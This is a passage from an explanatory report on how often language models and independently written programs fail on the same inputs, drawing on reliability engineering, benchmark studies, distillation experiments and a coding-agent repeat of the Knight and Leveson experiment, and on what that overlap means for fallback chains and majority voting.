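Engineers who assess nuclear plant safety often have too little data to estimate how failure rates vary with conditions, so they commonly simplify by describing the dependence between failures with one number, the beta factor. This is the probability that, when one component fails, the others fail too because of a common cause. The fraction γ in the earlier formula for two agents plays the same role.

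Littlewood gives an example from a 1981 report by the UK Atomic Energy Authority. A system has three components, needs two to work, and may fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. If failures were independent, each component could fail on 1.8% of demands, since 3 × 0.018² is just under 0.001. The report cites data that put beta, the fraction of a component's failures that come from common causes, between 0.07 and 0.4. It concludes that each component should realistically fail on no more than 0.5% of demands. A beta of 0.19 would give this figure. Common causes would then make the system fail on 0.19 × 0.5%, or 0.095%, of demands, nearly all of the permitted 0.1%.

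Littlewood questions the model's assumption that beta stays the same as components improve. Testing may mostly remove faults that are unique to one component and leave the shared ones. Beta would then rise as the components became more reliable, and improving each one further would do little for the whole system. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way.

### Are backups with shared failures still worth having?

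According to Ron and colleagues, Les Hatton argued in 1997 that using different programs can make a system usefully more reliable even if their failures are not independent. Knight and Leveson's results support this. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40, a reduction of about 94%. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one.

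Fallback with a perfect acceptance test would have done even better. The counts in Knight and Leveson's paper imply that, across all pairs of programs, the backup would have failed on about 2% of the inputs that the primary failed. That is about 36 times the share expected if the programs failed independently, but the backup would still have succeeded on the other 98%. One poor program, which mostly failed where the others did not, accounts for half of all the failures. Without it, the backup would have succeeded on at least 96% of the inputs that the primary failed.

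The rescue rate is high because no input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail. In the example with a θ of 0.6, most programs fail on a hard input, so the backup often fails too. A backup therefore helps more when a smaller share of the alternatives fail on the inputs that the primary gets wrong.

A backup that helps may still not be the best use of money. A second program can roughly double the cost of development, and an engineer could spend the extra money on testing the first program instead. Littlewood and colleagues note that testing has diminishing returns, because frequent faults tend to appear early and each remaining fault causes few failures. Past some point, a second program may therefore be the cheaper way to gain reliability, even if it shares some of the first one's failures. A backup is easier to justify for a developer who rents language models, because the second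 model already exists and costs money only when the harness calls it.

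## How often do different models fail on the same questions?

Language models are easier to study than separately written programs, because benchmarks test dozens or hundreds of them on the same questions. Researchers can count the questions that two models both get wrong. Several studies instead count how often two models give the same wrong answer, which matters less for a backup.

### Joint failure and the same wrong answer

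If two models both answer a question wrong, switching from one to the other leaves it unsolved, whether or not their wrong answers match. Matching does matter for a cross-check, which treats agreement between two models as a sign that their answer is correct. If the correct answer is D, a cross-check would flag the question when the models answer B and C, but not when both answer B. Matching wrong answers can also form a majority in a vote.

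Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two quantities with an exact formula. Among the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong,

share with the same wrong answer = J × E

J is the share of these questions that both models get wrong, and E is the share of their joint failures in which the two wrong answers match.

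In the earlier example, two models each failed on 200 of 1,000 tasks and both failed on 140. At least one failed on 260, so J is 140/260, or 54%. Suppose their wrong answers match on 84 of the 140, so E is 60%. Multiplying J by E gives 32%, or 84 of the 260 tasks. A cross-check would miss the errors on those 84 tasks and detect a disagreement on the other 176. A fallback chain would fail on all 140, even if no two wrong answers matched.

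If both models fail equally often, the rescue rate is (1 − J)/(1 + J), which gives 30% here, as before. The formula does not include E.

Agreement is a weak sign of correctness, even among answers from the same model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had models answer graduate-level science and competition mathematics questions 50 times each. The rank correlation between a model's agreement with itself and its correctness was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident.

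### How often do wrong answers match?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. Helm, run by Stanford, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. The other, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

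When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%. The chance level there was only 12.7%, because most of the questions have ten options. Nearly every pair of models exceeded the chance level.

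That baseline is accurate only if all wrong options are equally tempting, and they usually aren't. A well-written question often has one wrong option that matches a common mistake, and two models could both choose it even if they have nothing special in common. On benchmarks with fixed options, Tieman and Markou found that two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if wrong answers were spread evenly across the options. They therefore estimate the chance level for each question from the wrong answers of all the other models. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected under this stricter baseline, although it does not correct for differences in question difficulty.

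The 60% figure doesn't measure how often a backup succeeds, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. If the primary fails on 200 questions, the rescue rate would be 95% if the backup fails on 10 of them and 5% if it fails on 190. In both cases, 60% of the shared failures could have matching answers.

Kim and colleagues also report figures that can be used to estimate a rescue rate. On both leaderboards, a typical pair of models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. Dividing this by E gives a J of about 40% on Helm and 60% on Hugging Face. The overall rate at which the models agreed then gives each model's approximate failure rate.

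| Pair of models | Each model fails | Rescue rate if failures were independent | Estimated rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, average accuracy | 29% | 71% | 43% |
| Helm, both one standard deviation more accurate | 15% | 85% | 39% |
| Hugging Face, average accuracy | 54% | 46% | 25% |

These estimates are rough because they combine averages over many pairs, but they show a large gap between real pairs and pairs with independent errors. On Helm, the gap is wider for the more accurate pair. Better models make fewer errors, but other good models tend to miss the same questions. A developer who upgrades both models would see fewer failures overall, but the backup would not answer correctly on a larger share of them.

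Some of these rescues are also luck. A backup model that guesses at random among four options would appear to rescue about a quarter of the primary model's failures. Such lucky guesses are less likely in most agent tasks, which don't come with a list of options.

Overlap can be much smaller on other kinds of work. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by four models. Of 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had a major error from only one model, and none had one from all four. However, the study judged only translations that differed unusually strongly from the reference translations, so it could have missed errors that other models made on the same passages.

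### Errors in ratings and forecasts

When models give numbers, such as ratings or probabilities, their errors can also lean in the same direction. Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to score from 1 to 10 how well résumés matched job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They defined a model's error as its score minus the human one. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

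This correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common. Both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so if the person rated a résumé too harshly, both models seem too generous, even if they scored it independently.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens. A high correlation can therefore come from events nobody could have predicted, as well as from a flaw the models share.

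### Is a model from another company a better backup?

On average, models from the same company share more errors than models from different companies, but the effect is small. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from one company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where wrong answers matched about 14 points more often if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

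Models from different companies can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found that errors were modestly more correlated between models from the same provider. In a pool of 15 models, the average correlation between two models' errors on a mix of easier benchmarks was 0.53 within a provider and 0.46 across providers. On a harder benchmark, the averages were 0.40 within a provider and 0.38 across providers.

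Even a clear drop in correlation may hardly reduce joint failure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain this with a standard identity. If two models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term, p₁p₂, is the joint failure rate if the models fail independently, and the second term adds the effect of correlation. For two models that each fail on 20% of tasks, the formula gives 4% + ρ × 16%, so the example with 14% joint failure has a correlation of 0.625. A less correlated backup lowers the second term but raises the first if it is also less accurate.

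Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. Because a false claim has only one wrong verdict, models that fail on the same claim give the same wrong answer. The researchers compared model families using probes, which are small classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

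Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer can learn more by testing a candidate backup on questions the primary model got wrong than by checking which company made it. If that test isn't possible, accuracy is a reasonable guide, because two models can't both fail more often than the more accurate one fails.

### Can compression identify models that fail differently?

Testing candidate models requires questions with known answers, which a developer may not have. Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors from ordinary chat responses instead. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models, collected 50 responses per prompt from each model, and compared the texts with a compression program.

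Compression programs shorten a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two responses have similar patterns, compressing them together saves space. Let C(x) be the compressed length of response x, and C(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y. The normalised compression distance is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

For example, if two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. The distance is near 0 for identical responses and near 1 for responses with no common patterns.

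This distance also depends on the responses' length and characters. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response 20 times and measured the distances again. Shuffling keeps the length and the characters but destroys their order. They then used the shuffled texts to predict how far apart each pair of models should be, and subtracted this prediction from the real distance. The pair's diversity score is that difference averaged over the prompts. A high score means that the two models arrange their text less similarly than length and characters alone would suggest.

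The models then answered questions from ten families of benchmarks, five times each. Pairs with higher diversity scores gave the same wrong answer less often. The average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten families.

This association is modest and accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. It shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 when Tieman and Markou used stronger models to measure similarity in meaning. It also depends on the shuffling step, because under the raw compression distance, more distant pairs shared slightly more wrong answers.

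J is the relevant outcome for a backup, and the evidence on J is a little weaker. The correlation with J was −0.200 in the main analysis. With one of the stronger models of meaning, it was −0.101, and the interval included zero.

Choosing groups of models by their diversity gave a small improvement. Tieman and Markou picked the 200 most diverse groups of five and compared them with equally accurate groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the other groups, and 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had a majority. In a related comparison, all five members failed on 0.39 fewer questions per 100, which is the most that a five-model fallback chain could have gained from the selection. A developer without graded questions could use the diversity score to choose between equally good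 candidates, but the score would be a poor reason to accept a less accurate candidate.

### How often does every model fail?

A chain can include more than one backup. Chen measured the all-fail rate for pools of up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This rate limits any system that returns one of its members' answers, whether it uses fallback, routing or voting. If every member is wrong, every available choice is wrong, so

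highest possible accuracy = 1 − all-fail rate

The limit does not apply to a system that builds a new answer from several wrong ones. A retry might also succeed on a question that every model has failed once.

| Task | Models | Questions every model failed | All-fail rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
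| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to 3% |
| The same kind of science questions, without options | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

The intervals are wide because the rates are based on only a few questions. If two of the five programming problems had been solvable by some model, the rate would have been 4.8%.

For most of the questions that the best single model failed, at least one other model in the pool gave a correct answer. This was true of 37 of the 54 questions it failed on MATH-500, 6 of the 11 in programming, and all 20 of the multiple-choice science questions. To solve all of these, a system would have to recognise the correct answer whenever any model gave it. Chen also tried four routers, which had to choose a model from the question alone, on a smaller pool. They gained almost nothing over always using the best model.

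The science questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a set written to be hard for non-specialists. Guessing helps explain why at least one model in the pool got each multiple-choice question right. If 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is about one in three million. An all-fail rate of zero therefore doesn't show that, for each question, at least one model knew the answer.

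To test the effect of format, Chen removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers. For the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy on the same questions fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. The all-fail rate rose to 12.7%, but format may not be the only cause, because the pool was also smaller and removing models from a pool cannot lower its all-fail rate.

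The free-form answers were also harder to grade. Chen used a panel of five language models and counted an answer as correct if most of them accepted it. Requiring all five to accept it would raise the all-fail rate to 24.1%, while requiring only one would lower it to 3.8%. Chen excluded another 51 questions because at least one model gave no complete answer. These questions were harder on average, so the true rate may be higher than 12.7%. The free-form version is still a better guide to shared failures among agents than the multiple-choice one, since agents usually have to produce an answer rather than choose from a list.

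*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of the world's writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of them, or 5.7%.

### Why pairs of models do not predict longer chains

For a chain with one backup, the two models' failure rates and the correlation between their errors are enough to calculate how often both fail. Chen shows that for three or more models, even complete information about every pair is not enough to calculate how often they all fail. The table gives the outcomes of two imaginary pools, each with models A, B and C, on four tasks.

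| Task | Models that fail in the pool with no shared weakness | Models that fail in the pool with one shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model fails on two of the four tasks, and each pair fails together on one. Every pair therefore has a correlation of zero and looks independent. If B is the only backup for A, the rescue rate is 50% in either pool.

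Adding C as a second backup shows the difference between the two pools. In the pool with no shared weakness, at least one model solves each task, so the all-fail rate is 0%. In the other pool, all three models fail on task 1, so the all-fail rate is 25%. If the three models failed independently, the rate would be 12.5%.

Real pools look more like the one with a shared weakness. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between pairs of language models on MATH-500 and used it to predict how often all 67 would fail on the same question. The prediction was 2.1%, and the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4 times). The prediction matched the observed rate for two language models, but the gap grew as Chen added more. On the programming problems, the observed rate was 3.1 times the prediction, although that estimate rests on just five failures.

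Chen explains the pattern with a simple model in which all models fail on a fraction π of questions and fail independently on the rest with probability α. A chain of m models then fails with probability

π + (1 − π) × αᵐ

Suppose π is 5% and α is 10%. One model fails on 14.5% of questions, two models both fail on about 6%, and three all fail on about 5.1%. The first backup prevents more than half of the failures. The second prevents less than one more failure per 100 questions, and further backups cannot bring the rate below 5%.

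Kim and colleagues found a similar floor in a simulation of hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of these applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable, but applying to a firm with a different model helped them much less than it would have if the rankings had been independent.

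### Wrong answer keys

Some questions that every model fails may have an incorrect answer key. If the key lists B and the correct answer is C, every model that answers C is marked wrong for the same answer. Switching to a backup model can't fix this apparent failure, but a real user would have received the correct answer.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used test sets in 2021 and found that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, according to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. Those sets included photographs and film reviews, so the rate for language model benchmarks may differ.

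A few wrong answer keys can greatly distort the measured rescue rate of accurate models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 33 of them with wrong keys, and two models each fail independently on 5% of the others. The true rescue rate is 95%. The grader marks the primary model wrong on about 81 questions (48 real failures and the 33 with wrong keys). The backup gets credit for about 46 of these, so its measured rescue rate is about 56%.

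The distortion from wrong answer keys grows as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors while the number of wrong keys stays the same. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors. But wrong keys cannot explain most of the overlap on the leaderboards, because the average Helm model failed on 29% of questions, far more than wrong keys are likely to cause.

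Chen's all-fail rates are more vulnerable to wrong answer keys. If 3.3% of the MATH-500 questions had wrong keys, they would account for about 11 of the 17 questions that every model failed. Wrong keys would also produce the gap Chen found between large pools and the predictions from pairs, because they affect every model at once. The best model's score of 83.6% is low for these problems, which is another reason to suspect the grading. Chen had already replaced an answer-reading program that misstated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The low score might also come from the choice of models, since Chen excluded versions designed only for extended reasoning.

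The programming result is less likely to reflect faulty problems, because Chen kept only those for which a known correct program passed the tests, and discarded 77 of the 140 originally collected. All 18 models still failed five of the remaining problems. A developer who measures a backup model on past failures could similarly read the tasks that both models failed before concluding that neither can do them.

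### Shared training data and distillation

Companies train their models on overlapping web text and use similar methods, so shared training is a plausible cause of shared errors. If many web pages repeat the same false claim, several models may learn it. Tieman and Markou suspect that similar data, architectures and training methods explain why the 38 models differed so little, but they did not test this.

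The overlap alone cannot show that shared training data causes models to fail together, because questions of unequal difficulty would also produce it, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. To isolate the effect of training data, researchers would need to train otherwise similar models on separate data and compare their failures. On Helm, coming from the same company has a small effect on whether models fail together, which suggests that most of the overlap comes from something common to nearly all models. That could be the public web, the difficulty of the questions or the answer key.

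Errors have a more direct way to spread in distillation, where developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a mistake in several teachers and checked whether their students picked it up. The teachers ended a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs. Before training, the students almost never did this.

Students that trained on text written by the teacher learned the mistake almost completely and made it in about 19% to 23% of their outputs. In a newer method, the student writes its own text and the teacher scores each token (a word or piece of a word). The result of this method depended on the formula that turned the scores into training updates. The students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points with a formula called forward KL, but by less than 0.05 points with one called reverse KL over the same short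 training period.

The two formulas differ because reverse KL scales each update by the probability the student already gives the token. If a student has a 0.07% chance of making the teacher's mistake, reverse KL pushes it towards the mistake about 50 times more weakly than forward KL does. This protection was only partial, since three of eight runs acquired the mistake when Li and colleagues trained one student five times as long. Versions of that student that already made the mistake in about one output in 900 also came to make it much more often, even within the short training period.

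Most of the planted mistakes were about format, such as a missing list item or a repeated label. One was about content: a wrong limit on the number of results in a database query. Students trained with forward KL inherited that mistake too. None of the mistakes was a false belief about the world, so the experiments don't show how often students inherit those. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of classifiers that identify sprays of particles from collisions, suggests that students can also inherit ordinary mistakes. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same model trained without a teacher. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added.

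A distilled model can therefore be more accurate overall and yet a worse backup for its own teacher. Developers who choose two models from one product line may face this problem, because the smaller model may have been distilled from the larger. Models from different companies may also be related in this way, and outsiders often cannot tell. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that distillation was an important part of training DeepSeek, and that OpenAI alleges ChatGPT served as a teacher. If that is true, DeepSeek may have learned some of its mistakes from ChatGPT, and switching from ChatGPT to DeepSeek may not avoid them.

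## Do programs written by different models break on the same inputs?

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. They ran each program on a million inputs to see exactly where it failed, whereas a model's answer to a question gives researchers only one right or wrong result.

The agents received the original specification word for word, along with 15 worked examples and a function for comparing real numbers, but no suggested algorithm. They ran in five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and used 23 models, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model tried to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five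 produced one that crashed, and four produced one that gave wrong answers.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the average program failed on 387, about half as many as the average student's program. This comparison may overstate the agents' advantage over human programmers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that recounts the data, notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one.

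Two or more of the agents' programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Shape of Code gets slightly different totals for each language but reaches the same conclusion.

The ratio of 429 to 115 understates the problem, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or 18 do. The paper's voting results imply that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. If a developer picked a primary and a backup at random from the 48, the backup would fail on about 15% of the inputs the primary failed on, compared with 2% for the students' programs. Without the worst program in each experiment, the figures are about 30% for the agents and at most 4% for the students.

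Using a different harness or language did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, but overlap can be measured only in the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once. In 121 of these, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of those 121 pairs, 87 were from different harnesses and 81 were in different languages. Among the 210 pairs, 65% of those from the same harness failed identically, compared with 55% of those from different harnesses.

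Those percentages leave out the best backups, the programs that were correct on every input. These included all 11 Codex programs, written by models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Switching to any of them would have corrected all of another program's failures, while switching to a program with the common mistake would have corrected none of the 419. Each model wrote only one program per language, so the experiment doesn't show whether a retry with the same model would also have avoided the mistake.

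### The circle mistake

The 419 shared failures come from two of the specification's 15 conditions. Both test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that encloses the points and compare its radius with the limit. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points.

The smallest circle enclosing the flat triangle with corners A = (0, 0), B = (8, 0) and C = (4, 2) has a radius of 4. A and B are 8 apart, so no smaller circle can hold both. A circle of radius 4 centered halfway between them, at (4, 0), also contains C, which is 2 from the center.

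The circle through all three points has its center at (4, −3) and a radius of 5. If the limit is 4.5, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't. The error grows as the triangle gets flatter. With C at (4, 1), the circumcircle has a radius of 8.5, while the smallest enclosing circle still has a radius of 4.

The shortcut gives the right answer when all the triangle's angles are below 90 degrees, because the two circles are then the same. Many of the errors also don't affect the result, because one of the specification's two conditions holds if any set of three points fails to fit. A mistake about one set makes no difference when another set really is too large. This helps explain why a basic error in geometry showed up on only 419 inputs in a million. A program with this failure rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and catching the error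 with 99% probability would take about 11,000 tests.

This kind of masking can itself make failures coincide. Bishop (1995) explains in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that even unrelated mistakes become visible on the same inputs, the ones where nothing else hides them. Bishop suggests that the missile specification may be close to a worst case, and that masking alone could make joint failures 10 to 100 times as common as chance would. The overlap in both the 1986 and 2026 experiments may therefore be larger than it would be for most programs. However, masking does not explain why so many agents chose the wrong circle.

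People have made the same mistake. ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) describes an attempt to prove the correctness of code that students at Syracuse University had written for this specification. The code always used the circumcircle, even for triangles with an angle above 90 degrees. Models from several companies may have learned the error from similar human code, or they may have used the more familiar formula, as the students probably did. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, but a backup model would fail in either case.

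### When the specification is the shared cause

Ron and colleagues trace most of the faults to weaknesses in the specification. In the case of the circles, that seems too harsh on the specification. Whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question, and the agents that used the circumcircle answered it incorrectly.

Two other conditions are ambiguous. They require a program to check whether the angle formed by three points is far enough from a straight line. A program can check whether the inner angle is less than 180 degrees minus a margin, or whether the outer angle is more than 180 degrees plus the margin. The two checks agree in exact arithmetic, but a borderline angle can pass one and fail the other because the specification's comparison function treats numbers as equal if they are close relative to their size.

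The specification leaves open whether to use the inner or outer angle. Ron and colleagues' reference program, which supplied the correct answers, used the inner angle. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outer one and failed on borderline inputs. A backup model that happened to use the inner angle would have passed without being better at programming.

ORA objected that Knight and Leveson's original experiment counted any difference from their reference program as a failure. If several programs use another valid method, they will all differ from the reference on the same borderline inputs and appear to share a fault. ORA proposed running the reference program several times with tiny random changes to the numbers it compares, and accepting any of the resulting answers. The objection does little to weaken the 2026 result, because the circle mistake caused 419 of the 429 joint failures.

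In other experiments, ambiguity was a more important cause of shared faults. Bishop reports that the specification was the main source of common faults in most early studies, partly because testing removed other faults first. In one experiment with software to shut down a nuclear reactor, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, a study of 20 programs, found seven faults shared by several programs. Most were trivial and easy to detect, but the two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

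Ambiguous requirements do not always lead programmers to the same mistake. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. Gaps and ambiguities in the requirements caused every fault found by comparing the programs. Five of the faults appeared in only one program and two appeared in two programs, because the teams had interpreted the requirements differently.

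A second model may therefore interpret an unclear instruction correctly, but only by luck. Clarifying the instruction helps both models. In some later experiments, a coordinator answered the teams' questions and sent every correction to all of them. In one of these experiments, no faults caused by the specification were found after acceptance testing.

### What voting removes and what it keeps

Ron and colleagues combined the 48 programs into all 17,296 possible sets of three and let the majority decide each result. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set, a reduction of about 66%. For the students' programs, the reduction was about 95%.

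Voting works well against isolated faults. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, but on about 10,000 of these the other programs were right and could outvote it. Voting does not help when two of the three programs contain the circle mistake. Such a set fails on all 419 inputs, as many as a typical program with the mistake does alone. In 4,131 sets, nearly a quarter of the total, two programs with the mistake outvote one that never failed, so the set does worse than that program would alone.

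A fallback chain works if at least one program is correct and the chain's acceptance test recognizes it. The table compares the two methods on the 419 inputs, using the 18 programs with the shared failures.

| Programs in the set with the circle mistake | Sets of three | Majority vote | Fallback with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 11,890 | correct | correct |
| Two | 4,590 | wrong | correct |
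| Three | 816 | wrong | wrong |

The chain gives correct results in 95% of the sets, compared with 69% for the vote. But every program with the mistake had already passed 200 tests. A chain that used those tests as its acceptance test would never have called the backup, so its rescue rate on the 419 inputs would have been zero.

More tests would expose the mistake, but someone has to supply the correct answers. Ron and colleagues had a reference program for this, but a developer who asks an agent to write new software usually doesn't. The developer could instead have both models write the program, run the two programs on thousands of random inputs and look for differences. If the primary's program has the circle mistake, comparing it with any of 30 of the other 47 programs would reveal the mistake, while the remaining 17 would match it on all 419 inputs.

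This comparison requires a second program for every task, not just after a failure. When the two programs' outputs differ, it doesn't show which is right, but it does give a specific input to investigate. Three points and a radius are much easier to check by hand than a whole program.

### Overlap across 224 problems

A single specification with one tempting mistake is a narrow basis for general conclusions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems. They selected these from 1,651 by removing problems that were too easy, too hard or too short, and a few with several valid answers. Each model wrote programs in five languages, using prompts that gave a plain instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or asked for an unconventional solution.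 The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed three basic tests.

They then compared which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed. Suppose one program fails 5 of 20 tests and another fails 4. If the failures were independent, the programs would share 5 × 4/20 = 1 failure on average. The overlap score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual overlap exceeds that average. It is 0 if the programs share one failure and about 3.8 if they share all four.

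The average overlap score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted size. About 66% of pairs of programs overlapped significantly more than chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. Part of the increase comes from the number of tests. Each problem has ten ordinary tests and an average of 21 edge cases, and the maximum score, which two programs get when their failures are identical, is 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on 21. As a share of the maximum, the average score rises only from about 68% to 77%.

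Some tests are also harder than others, so even programs written independently share some failures, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Analyzing edge cases separately reduces this effect but does not remove it.

To measure how much the overlap reduces the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability of the vote if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

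Reliability is the share of cases in which a program, or a vote, passes every test for a problem. Suppose three programs have an average reliability of 88%, and a vote would reach 93% if their failures were independent. If the vote actually reaches 90%, it gains 2 points instead of 5, so its redundancy effectiveness is 2/5, or 0.4.

The overall figure for sets of three was 0.43. Mixing models made the largest difference.

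| What the three programs have in common | Effectiveness if it is the same for all three | Effectiveness if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

For all twelve models, voting worked better with programs from other models than with more programs from the same model. This supports switching to another model over retrying, although even mixed sets gained less than half of what they would have gained if the programs had failed independently. Changing the prompt had almost no effect on which tests a program failed, so asking the same model for an unconventional solution is a poor substitute for asking another model.

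The choice of the second model also mattered. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score, 0.80, and the highest effectiveness, 0.59. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two of the weaker models, had an overlap score of 2.40. Stronger models tended to overlap less with the others, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker models all made. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often.

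Even a good pair of models may not be more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS had the highest reliability of any pair, 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. In a vote, programs from the weaker model can outvote a correct one from the stronger model. A fallback chain avoids this if the stronger model goes first and the test does not reject its correct programs.

Several of the twelve models are old, including Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen2.5 models. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier systems and chose problems whose difficulty suited the models they tested. Newer models would probably solve many more of these problems, and the study doesn't measure how much their remaining failures would overlap. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the newer models failed less often, but they usually made the same mistake when they did.

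The test-by-test scores can also overstate how useful a backup is. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, which was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault, which was that they relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of the layout. A vote can benefit from the different patterns, because one program may be right where another is wrong. They don't help a fallback chain that has to deliver one fully correct program, because all 34 programs fail some test.

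On another problem, 254 programs timed out on large inputs because they used a slow method instead of a formula that gives the answer directly. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none. A backup model chosen from those four would probably have written a program that timed out too, but one of the strongest models would have avoided the fault.

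## What if the first model's error goes unnoticed?

A backup model cannot correct a wrong answer that passes the acceptance test, so the benefit of fallback depends on how many errors the test detects.

### How many errors remain

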